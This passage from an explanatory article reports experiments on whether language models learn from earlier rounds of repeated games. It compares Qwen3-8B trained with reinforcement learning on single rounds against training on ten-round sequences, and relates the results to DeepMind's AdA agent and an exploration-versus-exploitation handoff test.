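| Environment | What stays the same | What changes between attempts |
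|---|---|---|
| XLand 2.0 | Goal, rules, objects and their positions | The direction the avatar faces |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Goal, rules and objects | Positions |
| Alchemy | Effects of potions, values of stones | The stones and potions on the table |
| LatentGym | The hidden pattern | The task to solve |

Without a hint that there was a pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still starting from the middle in round 9, which is arguably reasonable. Models also failed after identifying a pattern. In a version with numbers from 365 to 10,365, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in round 10 that all the earlier answers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, and then guessed 5,365, the midpoint of the full range. In some games, telling a model the exact pattern lowered its score, because it applied the pattern too rigidly or broke the rules to fit it.

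Mittal and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. They trained one version on single rounds and another on sequences of ten, with the total reward from all ten as its objective, much as AdA was trained on whole episodes. The table shows total reward over ten rounds and, for the two trained versions, the change in reward from the first round to the last.

| Game | Untrained | Trained on single rounds | Trained on sequences |
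|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 (−11%) | 5.78 (+75%) |
| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 (−18%) | 7.13 (+3%) |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 (−5%) | 6.48 (+5%) |
| Word ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 (−2%) | 9.20 (+1%) |
| Secretary problem | 4.58 | 7.07 (+3%) | 7.60 (+24%) |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 (−61%) | 6.23 (+11%) |

Training on sequences of rounds worked better than training on single rounds in every game. In number guessing, the two trained versions began at about the same level, and only the one trained on sequences improved, which is good evidence that it had learned to use earlier rounds. In Wordle, however, most of the gap arose because the model trained on single rounds got worse. Its reward fell from about 0.6 to 0.24, while the reward of the model trained on sequences rose only from 0.55 to 0.61. The single-round model had never trained with a long history in its input, and the history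 seems to have disrupted its play. Training on sequences therefore partly taught the model to keep playing well when its input contained a long history.

The trained model did better than the untrained one on hidden patterns it had not met in training, by 55% on average. When the researchers trained it on three of four games and tested it on the fourth, it also beat the untrained model every time, by 14% on average. AdA was never tested this way outside XLand. In this test, however, the researchers did not include a model trained on single rounds of the other three games, so the gain may come from playing text games better in general. In number guessing, the trained model's reward fell by 9% over the ten rounds, even though its total was 20% higher than the untrained model's.

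### Who explored, and who used it?

Mittal and colleagues also separated exploration from exploitation with a direct experiment. One model plays the first $K$ of $N$ rounds, and a second model then receives the complete history and plays the rest. The reward from the later rounds is

$$R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B) = \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} r_i,$$

where $A$ is the model that gathered the history and $B$ the model that uses it. Changing $A$ while keeping $B$ the same measures how useful the exploration was. Changing $B$ while keeping $A$ the same measures how well each model uses what it receives.

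In number guessing, having the model trained on sequences play the early rounds, instead of the model trained on single rounds, raised the reward in later rounds by 1% to 17%, depending on $K$ and on which model played those later rounds. Having it play the later rounds raised the reward by 13% to 30%. Most of the benefit of training on sequences therefore came from better use of the history. Number guessing may exaggerate this, because even a player that ignores the pattern uncovers one of the recurring numbers each time it solves a round. In the other games, the relative contributions of better exploration and better use of the history varied.

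DeepMind's demonstration experiment did half of this by having a fine-tuned agent play the first trial and AdA play the rest. A complete version could exchange histories between agents trained with different curricula. If an agent trained with uniform sampling did much better when given the early trials of an agent trained with prioritised level replay, the curriculum would have improved exploration, not just steering or memory.
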